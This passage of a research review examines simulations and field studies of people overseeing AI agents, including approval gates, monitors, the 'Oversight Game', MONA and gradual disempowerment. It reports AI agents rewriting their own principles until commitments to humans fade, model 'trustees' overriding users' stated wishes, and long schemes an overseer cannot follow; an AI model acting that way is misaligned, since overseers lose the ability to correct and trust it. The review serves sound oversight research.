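With a better AI, delegation looks like a success for longer, and more starting points lead to complete loss of skill, but the loss of performance gets smaller (final column). This loss of performance occurs only because the model lets an unassisted person improve towards perfection. If people level off below the AI's skill, relying on it need not make their work worse. The loss of skill would still matter to an organisation that expects the same people to notice the AI's mistakes, although the model does not include reviewing.

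The person in the model is short-sighted because she reacts only to current results. Huang and Vishnoi analyse one remedy that adds a penalty to each delegated task to represent the future value of practice. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 would make the AI's error seem equal to hers, so she would have no reason to start delegating more. This penalty could come from her own self-control or from a deliberate obstacle to delegation. A fixed share also works in the model. If a rule holds her at 30 per cent, her skill settles at about 0.54, because she can no longer respond to the AI's better results by practising less.

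Huang and Vishnoi do not claim that their model is calibrated to real people. They varied it in several ways, for example by letting the person learn from the AI's work, and the person could still end up with low skill and delegating heavily. They also explain how to estimate the model's constants, partly by giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Until the constants are estimated for people who supervise agents, the model can show how a skill trap might work, but not how likely a particular team is to fall into one.

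### Stated wishes or long-term interests

An agent that faithfully follows a short-sighted person's wishes will repeat that person's mistakes. Denton and colleagues see this problem in how developers train AI models on what users prefer in the moment, assuming this will also be good for them later. They want developers to aim for people's long-term well-being instead. Someone, or possibly the model itself, would then have to judge what a person's long-term interests are.

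Political theorists have a similar dispute about whether elected representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles. They had a model write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. In the delegate role, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote.

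One version of the trustee role covered six five-year periods. The model scored the person's welfare in each period from 0 to 100, and a program added up the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

and voted for the option with the higher total. With α at 0.5, the last period counts for only a thirty-second as much as the first. With α at 1, they count equally.

On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, giving more weight to the long term mostly moved the votes towards the experts' view. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent in the delegate role to nearly 100 per cent. But the smallest model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the experts slightly less often as a trustee, largely because its answers on some issues depended on the wording.

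On contested policies such as immigration and public pensions, the votes moved towards the view the model gave when asked for its own. Agreement with that view rose from 57 to 72 per cent with Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent with GPT-4o. The change mainly affected people whose politics differed from the model's. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' views 19 per cent of the time in the delegate role and 62 per cent in the trustee role, while the figure for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

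These may be the same effect described in two ways. On every settled issue, the models' own answers already matched the experts', so a trustee that voted for its own opinion would have appeared to become better informed. Testing whether thinking about the long term improves judgement would require issues on which the model starts out wrong. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

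An organisation faces a less stark choice than the one in this experiment, because people can set a long-term standard themselves. If asked a month earlier, the manager with present bias would have approved the clean-up, and she could have written that preference into the agent's standing policy. When she later ordered the agent to clear the backlog, it could point out the conflict, ask her to confirm, and obey if she did. The agent would then be relying on her own earlier judgement and would not have to invent a view of her interests. If an employee's order conflicts with a policy set by the responsible owner, the agent should refer the question to the owner.

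This helps less when someone did not foresee the consequences of the policy she wrote, and a person in a hurry may confirm without thinking. But Milli and colleagues' results are a good reason to let her confirm. An agent may have an incomplete model of her, and if it does, obeying her may serve her better than acting on its own idea of what she wants.

### Learning when to ask and when to oversee

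An agent that asked about every order would soon exhaust the manager, so it needs to learn which ones to ask about. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated an agent and a person learning this together.

At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and the agent chooses whether to carry it out at once or ask. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can change the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave her no override when the agent acts at once, to study what would make an agent defer without being forced to.

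A proof shows that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the person is no worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both of them the same reward, which makes the result true by definition. It is harder for a designer to choose a reward that reflects the person's real interests. In one experiment, both players lost 50 points for an unsafe action, and the penalty for each question and each act of oversight was 0.1 points.

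That experiment took place on a grid with lava across the agent's usual route. The person could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so when she stepped in, the program chose a random safe move. Even with this limited help, the pair learned to avoid the lava entirely. By the end, they were asking and overseeing on about 28 per cent of steps, down from about half at the start.

Overman and Bayati then used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to act on vague instructions, for example to give guests access through a smart lock. Two language models played the agent and the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and the simulated person oversaw at 99.8 per cent. At safe points, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. Real people may be far less reliable, since Anthropic's human testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands.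 Overseeing in the simulation also guaranteed that the next step was safe, whereas a real reviewer can review a harmful action and still approve it.

Both players in the study discount the future at the same rate, so there is no conflict between short and long views. The penalty on the grid also arrives in the same step as the unsafe action. If the harm came some steps later, and the person halved its weight for each step of delay, she would still give up 0.1 points after the agent had asked to prevent a 50-point loss up to eight steps away, but not nine. With a penalty that large, even heavy discounting would not change her decision about harm that arrives soon, but it would matter for an agent whose mistakes are discovered months later.

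### The missing simulation

Nobody seems to have published a simulation in which a short-sighted person can override an agent that plans further ahead. In the closest studies, either the person or the agent has a different role.

In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), a supervisor tries to get a person with present bias through a series of tasks. The person gives up when the perceived effort exceeds the discounted reward. Here the short-sighted person does the work and someone else directs it.

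*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) models an AI that supports a person working on a task. At each step, the AI can make the person care more about the future, make the task more rewarding, or do nothing. Each intervention carries a penalty, and extra patience wears off by the next step. The AI has to infer from the person's behaviour how strongly she discounts the future. As in the invoice example, the AI gives a later goal more weight than the person does, but here she cannot overrule it.

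*MONA* (2025) reverses the roles by making the agent short-sighted. Developers train it to consider only the immediate reward for each step, while an overseer rates how useful the step will be later. This is meant to stop the agent from learning long schemes that earn a high reward in ways the overseer doesn't understand. If the overseer were also short-sighted, neither would take later consequences into account.

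A simulation of the missing case would need an agent whose forecasts are sometimes wrong. If they were always correct, the override could only do harm, and removing it would look best whatever the person was like. By varying the quality of the forecasts, researchers could find the point at which a short-sighted person's override starts to do more harm than good, like the 57 per cent threshold for the invoice plan. They could also give the simulated people different kinds of short-sightedness and test whether a forecast, an earlier decision or a record of past losses reduces bad overrides without discouraging good ones.

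## What simulations show when a whole institution is short-sighted

An institution can neglect its future even when each person in it acts sensibly. Suppose a company employs two fraud analysts to look for patterns that its invoice agent misses. Whenever payments fall behind, the finance director moves the analysts to the backlog for a few weeks, because suppliers are waiting and nobody has reported a fraud. After three years, both analysts have left for jobs that use their training, and nobody at the company can tell what the agent is missing.

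Four simulations from 2026 model institutions that lose sight of the long term or fail to act on it. None has human participants, so the results depend a good deal on what the researchers used in their place.

### A model in which capacity can only fall

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) considers governments that have handed many decisions to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). It defines policy myopia as the tendency to prioritise visible crises over less visible structural risks. This most resembles one of the three kinds of short-sightedness in individuals, attending only to what is vivid.

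Sahoo argues that policy myopia gradually takes power away from people. AI systems that compete for attention draw money and staff towards whatever is causing outrage, and institutions lose the experts who could have prevented the next crisis. The values designers first gave the AI then stay in force because nobody is left who could challenge them.

An equation stands in for the people. It describes how an institution's capacity C, its ability to contest and change what the AI recommends, develops from one year to the next:

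Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when the institution leaves its own capacity unused, and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly erosion under full delegation, δ (delta), at 8 per cent and the yearly loss from disuse, α (alpha), at 9 per cent. The table shows what these rates imply if the institution's behaviour stays the same.

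| Behaviour | Yearly loss | Years until capacity halves | Left after 15 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything, capacity unused | 17% | 3.7 | 6% | 2% |
| Delegates half, capacity unused | 13% | 5.0 | 12% | 6% |
| Delegates half, capacity in use | 4% | 17.0 | 54% | 44% |

A second equation makes delegation rise as outrage grows and as capacity falls. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, beyond which rebuilding would cost more than the institution would be willing to pay. Sahoo gives neither the level of capacity at that point nor the exact formula for delegation, so readers cannot reproduce the 15-to-20-year figure from the text. The table shows that an institution might have anywhere from almost none to about half of its capacity left by then.

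The larger problem is that nothing in the printed equation can raise capacity. Each year it multiplies C by a number below 1, unless the institution delegates nothing and keeps in practice. Sahoo tried slower rates of decline, which moved the point of no return to 40 to 50 years, and faster ones, which moved it to 8 to 12. He takes its appearance in every case as a sign that the result is robust. But a quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year will eventually fall below any threshold, so the simulations cannot be evidence of permanent decline when the equation already assumes it.

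The equation also conflicts with Sahoo's own claims that an institution with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check and maintain that capacity, and that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and decisions reserved for people. Both outcomes require capacity to be rebuilt, so the simulation behind the second presumably contained a term that the paper does not print.

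Adding such a term changes the outcome. The next table shows where capacity ends up under three assumptions, with invented rates of rebuilding.

| Assumption about rebuilding | If the institution loses 4% a year | If it loses 17% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the printed equation | 0 | 0 |
| Restores 5% of the missing capacity each year | 56% | 23% |
| Remaining experts train new ones, adding 0.1 × C × (1 − C) each year | 60% | 0 |

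Steady hiring and training maintain some capacity even under full delegation. If only the remaining experts can train others, capacity collapses when losses exceed 10 per cent a year and otherwise settles at a lower level. The decline is still reversible while some experts remain, because an institution that delegates less will start to recover. The single worker in Huang and Vishnoi's model also regained skill by doing tasks herself. Sahoo argues that real institutions will not pay for rebuilding. That may be true, but the argument rests on claims about incentives rather than on the equation.

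### Checking the rates and the budget figures

The 8 and 9 per cent rates are also poorly supported, so it is safer to treat them as guesses. Sahoo cites a 2009 psychology paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" as evidence that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month. One source for the capability that organisations lose when people in important roles change is a conference paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. The appendix also wrongly converts monthly losses of 5 to 20 per cent into annual losses of 8 to 12 per cent, when even 5 per cent a month compounds to 46 per cent a year.

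Sahoo then compares the model with US federal spending. By Sahoo's count, spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 (in 2020 dollars) and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86 to about 52 per cent of total federal spending.

Official totals rule out those percentages. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*, a US government record, puts total spending in 2007 at $2,730 billion. Sahoo's $150 billion would be about 5.5 per cent of that, and less after adjusting for inflation, because a 2020 dollar bought less than a 2007 dollar. *CBO Estimates 2024 Deficit Totaled $1.8 Trillion*, from the budget watchdog CRFB, puts total spending in 2024 at $6.8 trillion, so $92 billion would be between 1 and 2 per cent. Both of Sahoo's percentages would fit a total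 of about $175 billion, which may be prevention and crisis spending added together.

If the figures are right, a 39 per cent fall in prevention spending would still need explaining. But Sahoo does not list the programmes that count as prevention, and money is only a rough measure of what an institution can do. For most of those years, the government also had no AI to delegate such decisions to. The budget therefore cannot show that delegating to AI makes the loss permanent, though it might show crises crowding out prevention.

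It is still a reasonable hypothesis that repeated emergencies pull experts away from slow work, the institution hands that work to agents, and after some years too few people remain who can question the agents or train others to do so. Sahoo suggests watching for signs such as how often people challenge the AI's recommendations and whether experts leave prevention jobs sooner than crisis jobs. A company could also use planted cases to compare teams that lost staff to an emergency with teams that did not. If the depleted teams' catch rate recovers once their staff return, the loss at that company was not permanent.

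### Farms that rewrite their own rules

Institutions can also drift through many small revisions. Some companies let agents update their own instruction files after each job, and each update may look like an improvement on the previous day's results. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates this in an economy of 100 farms, each run by an AI agent. No agent plays the humans, who receive some of the farms' beer but make no decisions.

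Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, each agent picks one of two seeds to plant and meets a farm that grows the other crop. If both agents agree to trade, they make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. At the end of the round, 40 farms close and new ones take their place. The more a farm has invested, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits the parent farm's written principles.

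These principles are the agent's only memory between rounds, and its list can hold ten. After each round, the model has a one in four chance of rewriting one principle from scratch, using only the latest round's results. Every agent then revises its whole list. Chassang instructed the agents to keep existing principles unless they could merge them without losing information, and to add useful observations, such as which seeds grow well.

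Chassang compared four starting lists, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units given to humans | Units of beer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Enforcer: also refuse to trade with farms that don't promise at least 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
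| Norm enforcer: also refuse farms that are not selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer: as above, but less generous and less strict when others give little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

All the farms started with a principle of giving at least half, though the pragmatic ones could give 30 per cent when a partner made no promise to share. In the last 20 rounds, farms from the first three groups gave about 6 per cent. Their commitments usually faded gradually, as they became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth.

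Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline but meant losing trades. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but turned down so many trades that humans received about the same amount. The pragmatic farms gave humans about a quarter more than either, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The four groups ranked in the same order when the simulation was repeated with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

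Chassang's mathematical version of the game helps explain why strict enforcement fails. Suppose every farm is either selfish or an enforcer, the two kinds never trade with each other, and enforcers give away half their beer. An enforcer then invests only half of what it makes, so once more than a third of farms are selfish, the selfish ones grow faster and enforcers find fewer and fewer partners. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this by giving nothing and trading with everyone while they are in a minority, then sharing again when they are a large majority. In the model, they can last indefinitely if rewriting is rare.

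Nothing in the simulation stopped the drift. The pragmatic farms' share also fell over time, though it stayed above the others'. Chassang thinks this is because there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to restore it once it is gone. The pragmatic rule is also a poor model for a company's duties, because a firm that followed it would treat customers worse whenever its competitors did.

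The experiment does not separate two effects that work against the humans. Farms that give less expand more, and agents rewrite their principles with the last round in mind. Replacing farms at random would remove the advantage of selfish farms and show how much damage the revisions do alone, which matters more to a company whose agents do not multiply. Chassang also did not test a principle that the agents could not edit. A company can store its commitments to customers in a file that only the responsible owner can change, though the agents might still give those commitments less weight as their other notes pile up. Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to speed up the simulation, so its 100 rounds do not correspond to any number of months.

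### Boards that trust AI

Sahoo's hypothesis requires institutions to keep choosing to delegate more. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, studied this choice with simulated company boards. Each board has five directors, all copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The directors share the same written persona and decide by majority vote.

There were four personas. The AI-trusting director sees automation as the key to efficiency and thinks human judgment is often slow or biased. The sceptical director knows AI well but insists on checking its work and keeping decisions with people. The neutral director uses AI without strong views, and the generalist never mentions it.

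GPT-4o also wrote the proposals. Some would transfer executive authority to AI agents, while others were ordinary changes to operations. Some were sound, and others were persuasive but had one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as figures that did not add up or unlimited permission for unsafe actions. An AI adviser gave every board the same analysis of each proposal.

| Board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI | Other flawed proposals |
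|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Generalist | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

The sceptical board approved nearly all the sound proposals, so it was not simply refusing everything. The neutral board may be more worrying than the trusting one, because it approved almost every flawed proposal to hand over authority even though its persona had no enthusiasm for AI. Labelling a proposal as AI-written made no difference to the trusting board, but the sceptical board approved flawed proposals 13.5 percentage points less often when they carried that label.

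These percentages come from only 37 flawed proposals, each of which every board saw twice, once with an AI label and once with a human one. The personas also differ in more than their trust in AI. The sceptical persona advocates manual verification, so its board may have found more flaws because Mao and colleagues in effect told it to check. Five copies of one model with one persona are also likely to overlook the same things, whereas a real board usually has members who disagree. Mao and colleagues did not test mixed boards. The results are more useful to a company that uses an AI reviewer at an approval gate, since they suggest that a few sentences of instructions can greatly change how many flawed requests the reviewer approves.

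Mao and colleagues propose a loop in which AI systems that screen job applicants favour people who trust AI, until those people fill the board and delegate even more to AI. They tested the first step with 566 real CVs, which GPT-4o rewrote to express different attitudes to AI. When GPT-4o then screened two versions of the same CV, the AI-trusting version's win rate against the sceptical one exceeded its loss rate by 81 percentage points. Between different candidates for the same kind of job, the margin shrank to about 6 points, because differences in qualifications mattered far more. A preference that small would take a long time to produce a board of five enthusiasts, if it ever did. They also simulated screening and board delegation separately, so no simulated company hired its directors through the biased screener.

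### A fishery that makes its own laws

A short-sighted institution might do better if its members could change its rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests this in a simulated fishery where language models fill every role. They catch the fish, write the laws, vote on them and live under them, and nobody supervises them.

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game permanently. The fish that remain after each catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 fish a round indefinitely, more than the 35 they need. Under fatal scarcity, capacity shrinks to 56, which allows a catch of only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

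The agents write their laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters its effects. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round. Rehm counts a community as surviving if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if it expels some members. Each condition had 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

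| Condition | Survival without lawmaking | Survival with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity shrinks to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, lawmaking raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 runs to 30. This difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for the six comparisons in the study (p = 0.21). The improvement may be real, but the result needs to be replicated. Under fatal scarcity, lawmaking made almost no difference.

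Agents often proposed laws to expel members, which might have saved their communities, but voters under fatal scarcity passed only 3.4 per cent of these laws. All seven communities that first expelled someone in the opening three rounds survived, compared with only one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. This suggests short-sightedness, though Rehm points out that communities able to act early may have been healthier to begin with. Many of the rejected laws were also bad. Of 118 that named the members to be expelled, 91 would have expelled two or more at once, although a well-stocked lake could still feed four of the five.

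In Rehm's simulations of fatal scarcity, letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival to 15 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Giving the models more time to reason raised it to 27.5 per cent, because they proposed and passed more laws that expelled members.

A shared reserve of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, mostly without expelling anyone. If the lake stays full, five agents fall short by at most seven fish a round, so 100 units would cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. But 29 of the 40 communities with a reserve failed. The agents had to pass a law before they could use it, and they overfished about as much as agents in communities without a reserve. For a company, this suggests that money set aside for a crisis may do little good if managers still have to agree on how to release it once the crisis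 has begun.

A separate experiment gives the clearest sign that the voters neglected later consequences. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would expel a member. Only 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour when the ballot showed that a named member would be expelled at once, compared with 54.7 per cent when the expulsion would happen in a later round. Leaving out the name explains little of this difference, because only 15 per cent voted for the immediate expulsion of an unnamed member. The voters also seem to have understood the delayed law, since about two thirds of those who saw its summary mentioned the expulsion in their reasons.

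The voters might have had a better reason than short-sightedness. The delayed law would expel someone only if the fishery reached a certain state, and a voter could hope it never would. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell voters how likely expulsion was and vary only the delay.

The same problem can arise when a person or an agent approves a standing policy for a company, such as one that lets an agent close customer accounts if cash runs low. No account closes on the day of approval. An approval request could list the accounts that would close in a cash shortage, but this may only partly solve the problem. When Rehm added a line naming the member whom the delayed law would expel, 32.6 per cent still voted for it.

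## Judging which simulation findings apply to a real organisation

Simulated boards, farms and fisheries can suggest what might go wrong when people direct AI agents, but a company has to decide whether any of it should change how its own staff work. A result may reflect how people or language models behave, but it may also follow from a number the researcher chose or from an equation that allowed no other outcome. Five questions help to tell these apart:

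1. Who plays the human?
2. Where do the parameters come from?
3. Is the result built into the equations?
4. Do the stakes and time spans match the company's own?
5. Do any data from real workplaces point the same way?

A simulation that does badly on one question can still be informative about something else, as a test of approvals for robots shows.

### A gate tested with random approvals

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested software that keeps robots within set rules. A simulated robot arm on a mobile base proposed each action, and the software checked the proposal, monitored the action and could pause or reverse it. In one test the robot shared its space with people, so its riskier actions needed human approval. The software blocked every such request that lacked approval, but blocked none when the researchers removed the approval gate.

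In this test, a program rather than a person gave the approvals, drawing them at random regardless of the action the robot proposed. Qin and colleagues state that the test evaluates the gate and not the quality of human judgment, which they leave to a later study with users.

Testing a gate this way is still worthwhile, because a gate can fail to hold requests that it should. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, did not apply to commands sent directly by software. A company can check its own gate by sending it harmless requests without approval and confirming that none goes through. But the 100 per cent is the share of unapproved requests that the gate held, not the share of dangerous requests that it stopped. If the robot makes 100 dangerous requests and the program approves 50 of them at random, the gate gets a perfect score for holding the other 50, even though 50 dangerous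 actions go ahead.

Language models played the people in most of the simulations of institutions, so the results are more direct evidence about language models in those roles than about human directors or voters.

### An assumed curve of fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that decides whether an AI classifier or a person should label each image in a series. It allows for the person getting tired, but the person is simulated. Two formulas give the probability that she labels an image correctly after she has already handled n of them:

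warming up: s + (p − s) × (n ÷ n₁)²

tiring: f + (p − f) ÷ (1 + exp(k × (n − n₂)))

Here s is her starting accuracy, p is her peak accuracy, and f is the floor her accuracy falls towards. Her accuracy peaks after n₁ images, n₂ is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is.

Zhang and colleagues chose these values from ranges they set for each collection of images. For one collection, with sessions of 200 images, the middle of each range gives a person who starts at 80 per cent, peaks at 90 per cent after about 12 images, and falls to 84 per cent after 50 and 51 per cent after 100, before levelling off at a floor near 45 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that psychological research is a sufficient basis for such values. That research supports the general idea that people tire, but the floor ranges from 30–40 per cent for one collection to 60–70 per cent for another,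 and the study did not measure fatigue in people looking at these images.

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also got worse during a session, but sooner than the simulated person. Their catch rate had dropped by about two thirds after 50 or more prompts, whereas she is more accurate after 50 images than when she started. Anthropic's two figures don't show whether the testers improved at first, or whether their decline was gradual or sudden. The experiment also measures catch rate, while the simulation measures accuracy. A tester who approved every prompt would have nearly perfect accuracy but a catch rate of zero.

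How well people perform at the start matters even more than how their performance declines. The AI classifier labels 65 per cent of the images in this collection correctly, so the simulated person beats it for roughly her first 78 images and does worse afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that splitting the images between the two gave better results than using either alone. Anthropic's automated check, by contrast, blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers refused even when they were fresh, so giving the testers fewer commands to review would not have made them better than the check.

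The simulated person is also no more likely to mislabel a difficult image than an easy one, so the classifier can always hand over its hardest cases. But Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands that the check missed. Where people and software find the same cases hard, the simulation exaggerates the benefit of passing those cases to a person.

Zhang and colleagues varied the fatigue curve from almost no fatigue to a rapid decline, and their system still did better than the alternatives. This is good evidence that it works with different curves of this type. Before buying such a system, a company should use planted cases to find out whether its reviewers start out better than its automated check.

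### Results that the equations guarantee

One way to spot a result that was built into a model is to ask what outcome would have counted against the claim. No outcome could have done so in Sahoo's model of governments that delegate to AI, because the printed equation has no term for rebuilding capacity.

Part of the robot study has a similar problem. Qin and colleagues report that their monitor detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that occurred while the robot was acting, but detection was largely random, with odds they set through a "sensitivity" parameter. They recognised that this might look circular, so they tried sensitivities from 0 to 1. As sensitivity increased, detection rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6 per cent to 0.

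Turning up the monitor's sensitivity is bound to increase detection, and the robot does not continue a violation that the monitor catches. The drawback of high sensitivity would be false alarms, which the reported results of this test leave out. A company therefore can't use these results to choose a setting, although the researchers interpret them as showing a real trade-off.

Results that are built into a model's assumptions can still be useful if readers treat them as deductions from those assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi's equations for how delegation could gradually reduce a worker's skill are one example.

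### Stakes, time spans and rare events

Half of the trials in the robot study included an attempt at an unauthorised action. The software intercepted 96.2 per cent of these attempts and never refused a permitted action. Qin and colleagues think this was because permitted and forbidden actions were clearly separated in their simulation, and they expect some wrongful refusals in real use.

Suppose the same software wrongly refused 1 per cent of good requests. If half of 1,000 requests were bad, it would stop 481 bad ones and 5 good ones. An ordinary office may be closer to two bad requests in 1,000. The software would then stop about two bad requests and ten good ones, and staff would soon learn that most refusals were mistakes.

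Simulated time spans can differ just as much from those in a real organisation. Zhang and colleagues' simulated person recovers fully between sessions, so the simulation can't show what happens to a reviewer in her third month. The rounds in Chassang's farm simulation don't translate into months. In such cases, a company might take the direction of an effect seriously but should ignore any dates or percentages given for it.

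The stakes are also hard to reproduce. A simulated manager has no bonus to lose, and a language model playing a board member won't have to work at the company next year. These stakes might make real people more careful, or more willing to go along with a bad decision.

### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

The clearest field evidence on overrides predates today's AI agents and concerns forecasting tools. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal to free up shelf space. The buyers who choose the stock rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products.

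George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how a retailer tested whether its buyers overrode an algorithm out of pride or because they had information the algorithm lacked. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable, but for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. The overrides reduced profitability overall because most car parts are mature or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those.

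A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can get information elsewhere. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see early demand before independent retailers do. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time.

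The pattern resembles the result of Milli and colleagues' simulation, in which a robot that did not always follow orders did better than an obedient one unless its model left out something the person cared about. The comparison is loose because the retailer's algorithm predicted sales rather than a person's wishes. In both cases, though, the human decision was most valuable where the machine lacked relevant information.

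Randomly ignoring some overrides is a good way to measure their value. Decisions that people override differ from those they leave alone, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a similar design for prices. In the first of their two field experiments, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the price changes that people proposed. A company could likewise ignore some overrides of an agent's minor, reversible decisions, such as which day to pay an invoice, but randomly ignoring emergency stops would be reckless.

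### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant from the same pool.

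The test ratings predicted how long workers stayed. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences matter because the median worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days. The data include 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced. On average, the managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

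When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it by producing more per hour. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew better than the test. If they had, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant had turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. The result held when they included only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 per cent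 longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, but that estimate is imprecise.

### Short-sightedness, private knowledge or bias

Neither study measured how much weight people gave to the future, so short-sightedness is only one possible explanation. Private knowledge better explains how the car-parts buyers handled new products. They kept parts that had not sold yet, which a short-sighted buyer would have cleared out, and profited from them.

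With older parts, a buyer may have been reluctant to admit that an earlier choice had stopped working. She may also have been short-sighted, giving more weight to losing a customer who wanted the part than to the profit from stocking something else, because the lost customer is easier to imagine.

In the hiring study, the managers were mostly recruiters who did not run the daily work, so someone else had to cope when a new employee left after a month. A recruiter might therefore neglect the firm's longer-term interest because she was under pressure to fill ten posts by Friday, but she might also do so because she favoured people like herself or trusted interviews too much. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, but their data can't separate bias from error.

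Other field research suggests that the reasons vary. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, found that managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had badly designed incentives. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews research in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. It also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

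The field evidence therefore suggests that overriding a good forecasting tool often makes results worse, except where people know something the tool doesn't. It does not show that short-sightedness is the cause. A company could test this by giving some managers credit now for later gains and giving others a better forecast. If the credit changed managers' overrides but the better forecast did not, the managers were probably discounting the future.

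These findings also need to be applied with care to agents. A forecasting tool makes thousands of similar recommendations, so average profit is a fair measure of an override. An agent's worst action may be rare but cause a very large loss, so a reviewer who refuses many good actions may still be worth having if she prevents that one.

### Whether written procedures improve agents

Another way to guide an agent is to give it written rules before it starts. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested this on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare cases. Depending on the case, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment, decides such requests for the insurer, or manages a patient's care. The researchers placed a procedure of about 5,200 characters before the task and compared the same model's results with and without it.

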